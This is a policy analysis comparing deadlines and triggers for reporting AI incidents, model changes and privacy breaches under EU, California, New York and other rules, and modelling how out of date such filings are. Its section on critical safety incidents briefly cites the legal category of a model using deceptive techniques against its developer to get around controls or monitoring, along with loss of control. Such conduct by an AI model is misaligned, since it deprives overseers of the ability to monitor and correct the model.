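Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Some models would be retired before they have to comply. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, in January 2027. GPT-5 came out five days after the 2025 cut-off, so the grace period doesn't cover it.

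### California and New York

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because the state's lawmakers rewrote it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed and replaced the entire text, so 2025 descriptions of the act are often wrong about what it now requires.

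Both laws cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can pass the threshold after release. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the heaviest apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

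The first filing is a transparency report, which a developer must publish on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the contents: the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the safety document that developers already publish with many models, can serve as the report if it contains this information. The list doesn't include a snapshot identifier, so a regulator may be unable to tell which version a compliant report describes.

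The second is the report of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in specified ways such as through help with a biological weapon. Two others count only if they cause death or bodily injury: loss of control of a model, and unauthorised access to a model's weights or their theft or alteration. The last is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

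These definitions exclude falls in quality, privacy leaks and discriminatory patterns of answers. Neither state law requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it leads to injury, whereas the EU's code requires a report within five days. Deception is the only category that requires no harm to people or property, so it is the most likely to produce a report before any damage is done. It also leaves the most to the developer's judgement, because the developer has to decide whether the behaviour was deceptive and how much it raised the risk.

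A developer in California must report a reportable incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York gives developers 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule, and the report goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. In both states, the 24-hour notice can go to any appropriate authority, including the police, so the office that oversees AI may not be told first. Developers may amend their first report, but neither statute requires them to. New York's office could close this gap, because the act authorises it to consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident.

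The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are confidential. A large developer can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer specify that schedule in writing, while New York requires the office to agree to it. Both laws also require a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

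Only New York requires registration. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years or when ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The public learns about releases immediately but about incidents much later. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Each state's office will publish anonymised information every year on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. An incident in New York in January 2027 might therefore not become public until a year later, and then without the company's name.

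### Federal rules and their effect on state law

The federal government briefly received reports directly under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to disclose their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

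In December 2025 Trump signed an order that aimed to limit state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. No federal statute required AI developers to report safety incidents at the time. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a federal rule with the force of law. Three months after the order, Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act with its deadlines intact.

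In both California and New York, a state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rule then meets its state reporting duty by doing so. New York requires the developer to send the state office a copy of each federal report at the same time, but California does not. If California designated a federal rule, its agency could stop receiving incident reports from companies that chose this route and would depend on federal officials to pass them on.

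### The deadlines compared

| Filing | What sets it off | Start of the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of a model with systemic risk (Article 52) | Model meets the test for high-impact capabilities | Test met, or company knows that it will be | 2 weeks | Commission | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models | August 2025 |
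| EU: Model Report (Code, Measure 7.7) | Model goes on the market | Release | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | AI Office | Summary, where needed | August 2025, for signatories |
| EU: updated Model Report (Code, Measures 7.6 and 7.7) | Company has grounds to think its safety justification is materially undermined; for top models, six months have passed | Company learns of the grounds | "Reasonable" time, or before release of a deliberate change; then 5 working days to share it | AI Office | Summary, where needed | August 2025, for signatories |
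| EU: incident involving a model with systemic risk (Article 55; Code, Measure 9.3) | Serious incident | Company learns that its model was involved | Article 55: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, updates every 4 weeks, final report 60 days after resolution | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No | August 2025 |
| EU: incident involving a high-risk system (Article 73) | Serious incident | Provider or deployer becomes aware | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No | August 2026, but high-risk classification starts in December 2027 |
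| California and New York: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Release | Before or at release | Website | Yes | January 2026 (California), January 2027 (New York) |
| California: critical safety incident | Incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly report | January 2026 |
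| New York: critical safety incident | Incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; any suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly report | January 2027 |
| California and New York: internal-use risk summary | The calendar | Not applicable | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Same state offices | No | January 2026, January 2027 |
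| California and New York: revised safety framework | Material change to the framework | Change | 30 days | Website | Yes | January 2026, January 2027 |
| New York: disclosure statement | Operating in the state; change of ownership or details | Not applicable | Every 2 years, or on a material change | Office in the Department of Financial Services | List of filers only | January 2027 |

The event that starts the count matters more than the number of days in the deadline. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which could mean when an engineer sees odd behaviour in a log or three weeks later, when a committee concludes that it was deception of the kind the law describes. In New York, the count starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger appears to stop a company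 from delaying the count by putting off its decision, but the statute doesn't specify that the earlier of the two governs. The office could settle the point by regulation.

Article 73 goes furthest, because the provider's deadline can start running when a customer becomes aware of an incident. A hospital might know on the first day that a system has harmed a patient but not tell the provider until the tenth. To limit such delays, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 calls for deployers to inform providers within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

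None of the starting points covers the time before anyone notices an incident, such as the more than a week that Anthropic's engineers needed to find the Claude Code bug. A regulator can measure that delay only if the form records both when the incident happened and when the company detected it. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date on which the company realised that it had to report. An official can use these to see whether the company was slow to detect, classify or write up the problem. California and New York require their forms to include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Neither list includes the version of the model or the date of discovery,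 although California's deadline depends on that date. Both lists are minimums, so the state offices can ask for more.

### Who decides that a change is material

Incidents or calendar dates trigger most of the filings in the table. The others depend on someone judging that a change to a system is large enough to matter, and each law has its own test for that.

The EU AI Act's test for changes to high-risk systems is "substantial modification", an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Whether a change was foreseen depends on the initial conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. A provider can therefore keep some later changes outside the definition by describing them in advance. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand.

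This rule is useful because a provider that wants to retrain its system every month has to set out the limits of that retraining in a plan at the start, when an assessor can still object. It also avoids a new assessment every month for expected changes. But a broad plan could cover many changes, and for most of the uses on the Act's list no outside assessor will read it, because outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems. Other providers assess their own systems, so they write the plan, decide whether a later change falls within it, and carry out any new assessment. The authority can disagree afterwards if it learns of the change. Even a substantial modification requires only a new assessment, not a dedicated notice to the regulator.

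An older high-risk system comes under the Act if it undergoes "significant changes," a separate test that the 2026 amendments don't define. A provider could make a change in 2028 that it foresaw in its plans and still have to determine whether the change was significant under this test.

The test for a changed general-purpose model depends on who makes the change. If the original developer keeps training its model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat all of the later work as part of the same model's life cycle. Moving an alias to a newer snapshot therefore doesn't create a new model, and the developer doesn't have to submit a new notice under Article 52. The code does require an updated Model Report if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The examples in Measure 7.6 include further training,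 access to new tools or more computing power for each answer, if these materially change what the model can do. They also include a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses involving it or a similar model, and the discovery that earlier evaluations were unreliable.

This test is the broadest because it covers the tools and the setting in which people use the model, as well as the weights. It is also the hardest to enforce, because "reasonable grounds" depends on what the company knew, which the AI Office can't see from outside.

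Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Its duties as provider cover only its own modification. The one-third limit is easy to check, but it excludes nearly everything businesses do to adapt a model. A company that fine-tunes a leading model on its own documents might use a tiny fraction of that amount. System prompts, filters and connections to tools use no training at all, however much they change the system's behaviour. Computing power also doesn't track risk closely, because a small amount of further training can remove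 a model's safeguards.

California and New York let each large developer decide what counts as "substantially modified" but require it to publish its criteria in its safety framework. The published criteria bind the developer, and in New York the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. Outsiders can compare the criteria with what the company does, but a company that sets a high threshold can comply without reporting changes below it. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also publish a report for substantially modified versions, but they don't have to write a framework, so the term has no definition for them.

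The state tests also have a fixed scope that no framework can narrow. The duty to report applies to a version of the *model* and begins when the developer makes that version available to a third party. On a literal reading, a developer does not have to report a change to the system prompt, filters or routing, because these belong to the system around the model. It also does not have to report retraining a model that stays inside the company.

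These requirements leave out several kinds of changes that developers made in 2026. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so applications received answers from a different model overnight. Because both models were already on the market, this would not by itself have required a transparency report under California's law. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 answer some of the questions sent to Claude Fable 5, combining two models it had already released. OpenAI repaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna within days of release, which changed how the models behaved, but such a repair would hardly undermine a safety justification and probably falls outside every test. Neither state law requires a developer to tell the regulator when it retires a model covered by an earlier report.

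### Reporting rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Elsewhere, deadlines are rarer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty places with no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and South Korea. It excludes the United States and China. Using data as of 30 July 2026, the researchers checked every duty to report a serious incident for four things: a recipient, an event that triggers the report, a time limit, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if any of the four is missing.

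Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only six state a defined period. Three are the EU's: Article 73, the 2026 amendment that applies its deadlines to reports to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice. Two are Indian cybersecurity guidelines with a limit of six hours, and the last is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. The other provisions use words such as "promptly" or "immediately", leave the period to a later rule, or don't mention time. They point out that if a duty has no defined period, there is no moment at which a company breaches it. Article 55 has the same problem because it requires reporting "without undue delay", and only the code sets a deadline.

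Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a period for reporting and a consequence, two in the EU and one in Brazil. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting provision: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own and rely on EU law.

Outside the EU, the survey found no binding rule in force that requires the company behind an AI model to report a serious incident. The existing reporting duties fall on other parties. South Korea's statute on general-purpose AI sets a computing-power threshold but creates no channel for incident reports. A voluntary Korean guideline does create one, and asks banks and other financial firms to report immediately. The Korean government was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance AI that might fill part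 of the gap. India's five provisions apply to authorities, deployers, suppliers and online intermediaries, but not to model providers. In Japan, the duties are between public bodies and their suppliers.

These counts describe legal texts, not how much reporting takes place. Each provision counts once, whether it binds a whole industry or advises one ministry, and the EU's total includes instruments that interpret or extend one another. The survey is a working paper, and its database is still changing. Even so, its main finding doesn't depend on a few doubtful classifications, because for 78 of the 105 entries on incident reporting, the researchers looked for a duty and found none.

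Many of the reporting duties outside the EU use channels that regulators built for other purposes, such as reporting cyberattacks, money laundering or privacy breaches. The regulator already knows the firms, which are familiar with the reporting process. But these channels also keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger a report, however severe its effects. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has adapted its trigger and tells firms to file when a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes.

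Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, fall outside every binding duty in the survey. Two non-binding texts cover them. Korea's financial guideline calls for firms to report when an incident may occur, with no further test. Under the EU's code, the quickest way for a company to report a near miss to the AI Office is through an updated Model Report, but the company must first decide that the near miss materially undermined its safety case. Schwab and colleagues cite earlier research by Gomez and colleagues, who call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry": developers are the ones who can see a safety problem, and they also decide whether to report it. Gomez and colleagues found that California's law also has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

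Nobody in the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining reports across companies or noticing patterns in them. Each provider, deployer or public body reports on what it controls, so if three companies' models fail in the same way in the same month, each regulator may receive one report or none.

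## What privacy laws require, and by when

Privacy laws apply to AI systems because those systems process information about people. A developer may train a model on web pages that name private individuals, store what users type into a chatbot, or sell software that ranks job applicants. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It has no computing-power threshold, so it covers a small firm's chatbot as well as ChatGPT. It also covers models that a company never releases, if they handle personal data. The GDPR requires companies to report a data breach within 72 hours, but sets no deadline for telling a regulator that a system has changed.

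### Reporting a breach under the GDPR

Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. In March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and Italy's privacy regulator later faulted OpenAI for not reporting the breach.

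Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for reporting a personal data breach to the supervisory authority. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes this to mean a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. An engineer who spots a strange log entry can therefore investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin.

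From that point the controller must notify its national regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. If it takes longer, it must give reasons. It is exempt from notifying the regulator only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

A notice has to cover the nature, scope, cause and consequences of the breach, the categories of people affected, and what the company has done in response, according to the Greek regulator's guide, HDPA's *Notification of data breaches*. Three days is rarely long enough to find all of this out, so Article 33 lets the controller supply the information in phases. A company that knows on the third day only that a bug exposed some conversations can report that, then send the number of users and the cause when it has them. It must send the rest without undue further delay, but the article sets no date for the last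 instalment.

The company must also keep a record of every breach, including those it did not have to report, with enough detail for the regulator to check its decisions.

The 72-hour limit does not cover the time one company takes to tell another about a breach. Many businesses run their services on another company's model, and that company often handles the data only on their behalf, which makes it a processor under the GDPR. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller, here the business using the model, "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. Under the Board's guidance, the controller's 72 hours generally start only when the processor informs it. If a model developer took five days to tell a bank about a leak, the bank could report eight days after the discovery and still be on time. Under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, by contrast, a customer's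 awareness can start the provider's reporting period.

### The EU's plan to narrow the duty

The EU may soon change both the deadline and the threshold for reporting data breaches. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to report a breach. Companies would have to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk", whereas they must now report any breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The proposal is in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers have handled separately from the AI part they adopted in 2026.

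None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a first draft of their response on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October and kept both changes, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the two institutions then have to negotiate a final text. The 72-hour rule stands in the meantime (Diario Sabemos, November 2026, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*).

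Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed the extra day but expected it to make "very little difference" to most companies, because a first report has to be general and the details follow after an investigation.

The new threshold would matter more because it would reverse the default. At present, a company generally has to report a breach if it can't tell how serious the breach is. Under the proposal, it could stay silent unless it concluded that a high risk was likely. For instance, a company might decide that exposing conversation titles falls short of that and not notify its regulator.

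In a June 2026 draft, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies while leaving regulators access to the information they need. Companies would still have to document every breach. This is a fair answer to the problem of regulators receiving too many trivial notices, but a regulator would have to ask for the record and would need some reason to ask. The draft would also have the Board prepare common lists of breaches that do and do not carry a high risk, to be reviewed at least every three years, so new kinds of AI failure could take a long time to appear on them.

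### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR also requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The assessment covers the processing and its purpose, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the planned safeguards. For an AI product, it is the closest thing in privacy law to the safety report that the EU's Code of Practice requires at release.

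The controller must review the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. This test is broad because it depends on the risk to people, regardless of whether the controller has changed the weights, a filter or the system prompt. However, the article sets no deadline for the review and does not require the controller to send the result to anyone.

A regulator sees an assessment before launch only through prior consultation under Article 36. The controller must consult the regulator if the assessment shows that the processing would still carry a high risk after the planned safeguards. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to give written advice. It can extend this by six weeks for a complex case if it tells the controller within a month, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information it has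 requested. A missed deadline does not count as approval, because the regulator can still intervene later.

Fourteen weeks is longer than the ten weeks or so that OpenAI and Anthropic typically take to replace their best models. A developer that consulted about one model could have the next one ready before it received an answer. But the developer itself judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk, so it can usually conclude that it does not need to consult.

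Otherwise, the GDPR does not generally require a company to submit or publish its assessment, though a regulator can order the company to hand it over. Under the Council's June draft, a single EU list of processing that requires an assessment would replace the national lists, and companies would get a common template. Regulators could then compare assessments more easily but would not receive them sooner.

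### California's risk assessments

California's privacy regulations set dates for much of what the GDPR leaves open. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026), and apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act.

The state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), lists the activities that a business must assess before starting them, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information such as medical details, and using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The list also covers training such technology on personal information and training a system to recognise faces or emotions. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions must explain in its assessment the system's logic, including any assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. A business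 that was already doing any of these things when the rules took effect has until 31 December 2027 to complete its assessment (Morgan Lewis, *CCPA risk assessment requirements and best practices*, 2026).

Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years. They must also update it as soon as feasible after a material change, and within 45 calendar days at the latest. The regulations define a change as material if it creates new negative effects on people's privacy, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. Numerous consumer complaints about the risks can indicate a material change.

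This definition covers changes to the system around the model, which California's AI law, SB 53, probably doesn't cover. A business that loosens a filter may have made a material change even if the model is the same. The business still decides whether the definition applies, but unlike large developers under SB 53, it can't write its own.

The 45 days also run from the date of the change, while most incident deadlines run from discovery, so a business that relies on someone else's model could miss the deadline. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor. If the switch made a Californian employer's hiring tool more likely to reject disabled applicants, the employer would have had until 22 November to update its assessment, whether or not it had noticed the switch. Companies that supply decision-making technology must give their business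 customers the facts they need for their own assessments, but this rule covers only technology trained on personal information and sets no deadline for providing the facts.

### How old the first Californian filings will be

For assessments carried out in 2026 and 2027, businesses must make their first submission to the CPPA by 1 April 2028. An assessment completed on 1 January 2026 could be 821 days (27 months) old by then, while one completed on 31 December 2027 would be 92 days old. After that, businesses must report each calendar year's assessments by the following 1 April, so assessments will be between three and 15 months old if businesses file on the last day.

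Most of OpenAI's recent models are due to last less than 27 months. If a company assessed a recruitment tool built on GPT-5 in January 2026, OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 would force the company to switch models more than 15 months before the submission was due.

Little in the submission can go out of date, because it does not describe any system. It gives the business's name and contact, the period covered, the number of assessments for each type of activity, and the categories of personal information involved. An executive must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments and that the information is correct. The agency can use the submission to decide whom to question, but can't tell from it which model a business uses or what has changed.

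The agency needs the full reports for that, and it or the state's attorney general can demand them at any time. The business then has 30 calendar days to provide them. Even a full report can lawfully be out of date. If a business changed its system on 1 June and the agency asked for the report on 2 June, the report would be due by 2 July, but the update could be due as late as 16 July. Businesses must keep the original and every update for as long as the processing continues, or for five years after completing the assessment if that is longer, so the agency can at least compare versions.

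### Changes in behaviour that are not breaches

A change in a model's behaviour can affect people's privacy without starting any reporting deadline. Suppose a developer points an alias to a newer snapshot, and the new model more readily guesses users' religion or health from the way they write, even if they never supplied that information. No security measure has failed and nobody has gained unauthorised access to data, so the event isn't a breach and Article 33 doesn't apply.

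The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so an update that made a chatbot invent more criminal records for real people could break the law on a large scale without any breach of security. Much of what the Canadian privacy regulators criticised in OpenAI's case, such as collecting personal information too broadly and giving answers without sources, would not have triggered a breach notice either.

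Cases in which a model repeats personal details that it memorised in training are harder to classify. If an update weakened a filter that had stopped a chatbot from giving out private phone numbers, the company could treat this as a drop in quality or as an unauthorised disclosure. The June draft from the Council of the EU lists this "regurgitation" among the risks that developers should minimise by technical means. If a company's filter for that purpose failed, it would be harder to argue that nothing had gone wrong with its security. But the company makes the first judgement, and a regulator cannot review that judgement if it receives no notice.

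Changes like these may still require a company to update its own documents. Under the GDPR, it must review its impact assessment if the risk has changed. In California, it has 45 days to update its risk assessment if the activity is on the list and the change is material. The California regulations include discrimination and psychological harm among the possible negative effects. In both places, the company keeps the update in its own files.

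### Privacy law and AI law compared

| Requirement | What sets it off | Start of the clock | Deadline | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: breach notice | Breach of security involving personal data, unless a risk is unlikely | Controller becomes aware | 72 hours where feasible, with the rest in phases | Provisional notice, then details |
| GDPR: breach notice as the Council proposes | Breach likely to result in a high risk | Controller becomes aware | 96 hours | The same, through a national portal |
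| GDPR: impact assessment | Processing likely to result in a high risk | Not applicable | Before processing starts; review when the risk changes, with no fixed date | Nothing unless it asks |
| GDPR: prior consultation | Risk still high after safeguards | Regulator receives the request | Regulator's advice within 8 weeks, or 14 if extended, plus any pauses | Assessment, before processing starts |
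| California: risk assessment | Listed activity | Not applicable | Before processing starts, or by 31 December 2027 for existing activities; review every 3 years | Nothing unless it asks |
| California: updated assessment | Material change | Date of the change | 45 days | Nothing unless it asks |
| California: summary of assessments | Assessment carried out or updated | Not applicable | 1 April of the following year; first due 1 April 2028 | Number of assessments, types of data, attestation |
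| California: full assessment | Request from the agency or attorney general | Request | 30 days | Full report |

Privacy law usually requires faster reporting than AI law after something goes wrong. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline matches New York's for AI incidents and is much shorter than the 15 days California allows under SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice sets a shorter deadline than the GDPR only for disruptions of critical infrastructure. Like the GDPR, AI laws allow incomplete first reports, but California and New York don't require developers to supply the missing facts later. The GDPR and the code do require this, though only the code sets dates for the updates.

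AI law gives regulators more information at a model's release than privacy law does. Signatories of the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a Model Report, and California requires a public report. A privacy regulator usually receives nothing at release, and may first learn about a product from the news or a complaint.

One event can trigger both kinds of law. If attackers stole a model's weights along with its users' conversations, the developer would normally have to notify its privacy regulator about the conversations within 72 hours. If it had signed the code, it would also have to report the theft of the weights to the AI Office within five days. The GDPR does not require a breach notice to include the model's version, so the privacy regulator could know whose conversations had leaked without knowing whether the system that leaked them was still running.

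## How out of date a filing is when it arrives

California gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically release a new model about every four weeks. A report sent on the last permitted day will therefore often be about a system the developer has since changed. How often this happens depends on the delay, the average interval between changes, and how evenly the changes are spaced.

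Network engineers measure the same problem with a quantity called the age of information, which *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser. The age is the time since the receiver's newest update was created. Early work concerned cars that send each other safety messages. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that the age grows by one second every second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

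A 40-day-old report is still accurate if the system hasn't changed, while a two-day-old report may describe a version that the company has already replaced. *The Age of Gossip in Networks* (Yates, 2021) therefore measures age in versions instead of seconds. Version age is how many versions behind the receiver is, so it stays at zero until something changes. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023) recommends this measure for information that changes in steps and ordinary age for quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. New model versions arrive in steps, but a regulator can calculate version age only if filings identify the version.

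### Reports due after an event

Suppose a company's system changes exactly every u days, and the company reports an incident on the last permitted day, D days after discovering it. If the discovery is equally likely to fall anywhere between two changes, the chance that the system changes before the report is D/u. With a 15-day deadline and a change every 30 days, that is 50%, because the system changes before the report only if the discovery falls in the second half of the interval. If D is at least as long as u, a change is certain.

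Changes may also come at random, with the same small chance every day regardless of when the last one was. The chance of at least one change before the report is then 1 − exp(−D/u), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the average interval is 30 days, the chance that a given day passes without a change is about 29/30, and the chance of 15 such days in a row is (29/30)^15, or about 60%. The exponential formula allows a change at any moment, not just once a day, and gives 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that the system has changed.

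Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this formula for a search engine whose stored copy of a web page may differ from the live page. They tracked 270 websites for more than four months and found that a model with random timing fit the changes well.

The table applies both formulas to a system that changes every 30 days on average.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Chance of a change, regular intervals | Chance of a change, random intervals |
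|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Imminent danger, California and New York | 3% | 3% |
| 72 hours | GDPR breach notice; New York incident report | 10% | 10% |
| 5 days | Theft of model weights, EU code | 17% | 15% |
| 10 days | Death, EU | 33% | 28% |
| 15 days | California incident report | 50% | 39% |
| 45 days | Updated privacy risk assessment, California | 100% | 78% |

Random timing gives the lower figure because some changes fall close together, leaving longer quiet periods elsewhere. The difference is small for deadlines of a few days. If changes are random, shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours cuts the chance from 39% to 10%. Shortening it further to 24 hours removes only about another six percentage points.

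### Reports due at regular intervals

A periodic report also ages between deliveries. If a regulator receives a report every T days and each takes d days to become usable, the information is d days old when it becomes usable and d + T days old just before the next report replaces it. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is d + T/2. Information from a quarterly report is 45 days old on average if the report is usable immediately, and 75 days old if it takes a month to prepare and read.

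The regulator's latest report is on average d + T/2 old, where d is the reporting delay and T is the time between reports. Dividing this by u, the time between system changes, gives the average number of versions the regulator is behind. If a system changes every 30 days and reports arrive without delay, that average is 1.5 versions with quarterly reports and about six with annual reports.

These averages assume that reports are evenly spaced. Yates and colleagues give a more general formula, in which long gaps count for more because the regulator spends more days in them. This could matter in California and New York, where a large developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. If a company's reports were alternately 30 and 150 days apart, it would file as often as one that reported every 90 days, but its regulator's information would be 65 days old on average instead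 of 45. Yates's results imply that a regulator who relied on requests made at random times, averaging one a quarter, would be three versions behind, twice as far as with a fixed schedule.

The share of time for which the latest report is still current takes one more step. If changes are random, a report that is *a* days old is still current with probability exp(−a/u). Averaging this over every age from d to d + T gives

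(u/T) · exp(−d/u) · (1 − exp(−T/u)).

When d is zero, this is Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for copies refreshed in a fixed order. For a system that changes every 30 days on average, a quarterly report that arrives at once is current about 32% of the time, and an annual report about 8%. If the quarterly report takes a month to arrive, it is current only 12% of the time. Even with no delay, the company would have to report every 48 days to keep the regulator's information current half the time, and every two weeks to keep it current 80% of the time.

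If changes came exactly 30 days apart, a quarterly report filed just after a change would be current for 30 of the next 90 days, and one filed just before a change would be current for almost none of them. On average, a report would be current for 17% of the quarter, about half the figure for random changes.

A regulator who oversees several companies is less likely to have current reports from all of them than from any one. If three companies each change their systems at random times, once every 30 days on average, and all report quarterly on the same day, about one of the three reports is current on average. All three are current only 11% of the time.

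Asking for more frequent reports helps less when a system changes quickly. Doubling the frequency of quarterly reports would raise the share of time they are current from 56% to 74% for a system that changes every 70 days, but only from 6% to 11% for one that changes every five days. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that refreshing the fastest-changing pages more often than the others can be a poor use of a search engine's capacity. Yates and colleagues describe networks in which sending updates as fast as possible makes the receiver's information older, because the updates wait in a queue. A regulator with few technical staff could have the same problem, since every extra filing lengthens d for the others.

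### Results for the measured intervals

The next table applies the formulas to the intervals measured at the leading developers. It assumes random changes and reports that arrive at once.

| | Minor update (28 days) | New flagship (70 days) | Retirement (555 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a change before the report** | | | |
| 24 hours | 4% | 1% | under 1% |
| 72 hours | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 15 days | 41% | 19% | 3% |
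| **Share of time the latest report is current** | | | |
| Quarterly | 30% | 56% | 92% |
| Every six months | 15% | 36% | 85% |
| Annual | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| **Average number of changes missed** | | | |
| Quarterly | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Annual | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Quarterly reports work fairly well for a regulator who only needs to know which model is a company's best, but not for one who needs to know exactly what is running. Companies rarely retire a model in its first year, so the retirement column overstates the risk for a new model and understates it for an old one.

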